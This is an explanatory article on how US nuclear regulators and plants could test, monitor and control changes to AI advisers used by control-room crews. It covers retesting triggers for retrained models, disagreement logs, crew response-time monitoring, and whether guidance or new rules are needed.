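The 50.59 tests may change. According to the American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp*, NRC has proposed letting plants use quantitative risk results to show that a change causes no "more than minimal" increase. On 28 October, *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) described a different rule as the first major reactor rule finalised under the executive order that NRC cites for the overhaul, so the 50.59 changes were apparently still a proposal then.

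Risk calculations would work better for a pump with decades of failure records than for an AI adviser. The three regulators wrote in 2024 that no method existed to quantify the failure probability of an AI component. In the illustrative budget, 2.6 per cent of crews finish late without AI. With an adviser, 2.1 per cent finish late if it is 97 per cent accurate, and 3.1 per cent if it is 95 per cent accurate. A small error in the assumed accuracy could therefore make a harmful change look like an improvement, and the plant would need to test the adviser on several hundred different events to tell those two accuracies apart.

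### Phase 4: after the crews have passed

Phases 1 to 3 of Attachment A cover the paper analysis, the preliminary check and the full simulator test. Phase 4 covers the years that follow, when changes to the plant, its procedures or its training could make operators slower or less reliable. The plant must have a documented strategy for tracking whether operators can still perform the credited actions as the safety analysis assumes.

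The NRC does not expect the plant to repeat the full test periodically. The plant can combine the monitoring with existing programmes, such as regular training for licensed operators. It keeps the results on site for inspectors and does not have to report them. If the monitoring reveals a problem, the plant needs a formal way to tell both the operations managers and the design organisation, and it must correct the problem promptly.

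Phase 4 also covers what operators depend on. The plant must prevent accidental changes to the procedure steps that direct a credited action. Before modifying the control room, the plant must check that the new design still supports the safety analysis. Designers receive training in how the action depends on the equipment, so that an engineer who moves a display knows which operator relies on it.

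For AI, the plant would have to apply the same controls to everything that shapes the advice, including the model, its settings, the alarm rules, the sensor inputs, the stored procedures and the screen that displays the result. A plant that uses a language model run by an outside supplier would also need to stop the supplier from updating the model unannounced. The three regulators warn that when a system changes its behaviour in response to new data, earlier confirmation of its performance can quickly become obsolete. The simplest remedy is to freeze the version that crews tested and allow changes only through the plant's normal design process.

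### Which changes call for a new test?

Attachment A does not specify how much testing each kind of change needs. A plant could reasonably use three levels: a consistency check of the software against the procedures, a partial simulator test of the affected events with some crews, and a full test with all crews. The following scheme would apply these levels to AI.

| Change | Consistency check | Partial simulator test | Full simulator test |
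|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | Always | If the advice or its timing changes in an event with a credited action | If the model gives a new kind of advice |
| New alarm rule | Always | If it changes what crews see during a credited action | If it changes the alarm display in most events |
| Revised procedure | Always | If it changes the steps, order or timing of a credited action | If it changes how the crew divides the work |
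| New display | Always | If crews use it during a credited action | If it replaces the main way of reading alarms or advice |
| AI starts carrying out steps itself | Always | Before the full test | Always |

A consistency check takes little effort, so there is not much reason to skip it even for a small change. Correcting an alarm limit can make the software inconsistent with an unchanged procedure. A new display needs the check too, because an alarm that a procedure step depends on may no longer appear on the main screen.

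For a retrained model, the plant can replay a library of recorded events and compare the new advice with the old. It needs to compare them event by event, because a model that is more accurate overall can still make new errors. Suppose the old model was wrong in 15 of 300 events and the new one is wrong in nine, but the old model handled five of those nine correctly. Crews may have learned to trust the advice in those five events, so the plant should run those five events in the simulator first.

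The engineers should also time the new model, because a replay that compared only the answers would not show a delay. Suppose retraining raised the adviser's accuracy from 95 to 97 per cent in the illustrative budget, but the new model took 40 seconds longer to answer and crews waited for it. The rate of late finishes would then be 2.7 per cent, no better than without AI.

Small changes can also add up. If six updates each add 20 seconds, together they cancel the two minutes that correct advice saves in the illustrative budget. Engineers should therefore compare each new version with the last one that crews tested in the simulator, not just with the version it replaces.

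A partial test with three crews can show that a new display confuses people, because a serious problem will probably trouble at least one crew. However, three successes are too few to show that the action is reliable. To show that, the plant has to combine the result with the earlier full test, which it can do only if the old and new versions are still similar enough.

### Monitoring the crews between tests

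Operators can become slower even if nobody changes the software. The evidence that people lose skills when AI takes over part of their work is thin, but a plant can look for the loss by having crews practise without the AI. US operators already take an operating test every year, so an instructor could switch the AI off in some of those scenarios and in ordinary training sessions. The instructor should record the completion time as well as whether the crew succeeded, because a crew can become slower and still finish in time.

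The adviser also needs to fail partway through some sessions, because a crew that knows from the start that it has no AI will follow the plant's readings more closely. The three regulators recommend that training cover how to recognise an AI failure, take over and bring the AI back into use.

A log of disagreements can show whether crews are still checking the advice. Each entry would record the advice, the applicable procedure step, the crew's decision, how long the decision took, and whether the crew or the advice was correct. Most entries would come from the simulator or from minor disturbances, since serious events are rare.

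However, a short log may mean that crews are not challenging wrong advice. If an adviser is wrong in 5 per cent of 200 events, it gives wrong advice about ten times. If the crews record only three disagreements, they failed to challenge it at least seven of those times. Someone therefore has to work out afterwards what the right advice would have been, which is easiest in the simulator because the instructor chose the fault.

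Response times can reveal a gradual decline, but only after many runs. With the illustrative standard deviation of three minutes, the plant would need about 140 runs before and 140 after to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an average slowdown of one minute. Comparing each crew with its own earlier times in similar events would require fewer runs. If the differences between a crew's earlier and later times have a standard deviation of two minutes, about 30 pairs would be enough.

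A sensible rule would be to investigate whenever any crew's time plus the margin reaches the time available. The plant should not wait for a statistically clear trend when one crew is close to that limit. In the earlier six-crew example, a delay of half a minute would bring the slowest crew to it. The investigation should compare the times for individual steps to find the cause. If crews take longer than before to check the advice but no longer to operate the valves, the cause probably lies in the adviser or its display.

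### Does AI need rules of its own?

Those who consider the existing framework sufficient can point out that the safety requirement has not changed. Operators must finish in time whether they learn of a fault from a gauge, a colleague or a neural network. The testing in Attachment A covers the crew, displays, procedures and software together, so it can expose a bad AI adviser without AI-specific provisions. The NRC says its current framework is "generally sufficient", though some areas may benefit from clarification. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, also favours a flexible framework, partly because detailed rules might discourage useful products.

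Fierce Network's opinion piece *Unregulated nuclear AI is here* mocks NRC for holding that existing rules are adequate while acknowledging that it has none for AI. The two statements are compatible, since a general rule can cover a technology it does not name. But Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025) reports that NRC was looking at more concise requirements, even though its review had found the regulations flexible enough to cover many new uses. The working group also listed making no changes among its less desirable options.

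A better objection is that the existing methods leave out decisions that determine whether an AI adviser passes. Attachment A does not specify how often the advice should be wrong in the simulator. A plant could test six crews with perfect advice, meet both pass rules and learn nothing about how crews recover when the advice is wrong. Attachment A also does not define when a retrained model still counts as the system the crews tested. Boring and colleagues developed their evaluation framework for language models because such systems need methods that others can scrutinise. Sherry and Bashatah want updated standards wherever the operator's main job has become stepping in when automation fails.

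There is therefore a stronger case for guidance than for a new regulation. The time limit and the two pass rules can stay as they are. NRC could add a short supplement that requires tests with wrong, late and missing advice, and lists the software changes that make another test necessary. The supplement would be quicker to revise than a regulation, which matters when models change every few months.

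Dennis acknowledges that without such a supplement, applicants and reviewers find it hard to judge whether an application is complete. He reports that early meetings and draft documents have helped with current AI projects. A plant could use such a meeting to agree with NRC, before any crew enters the simulator, on how many runs will include wrong advice and what will count as a pass.
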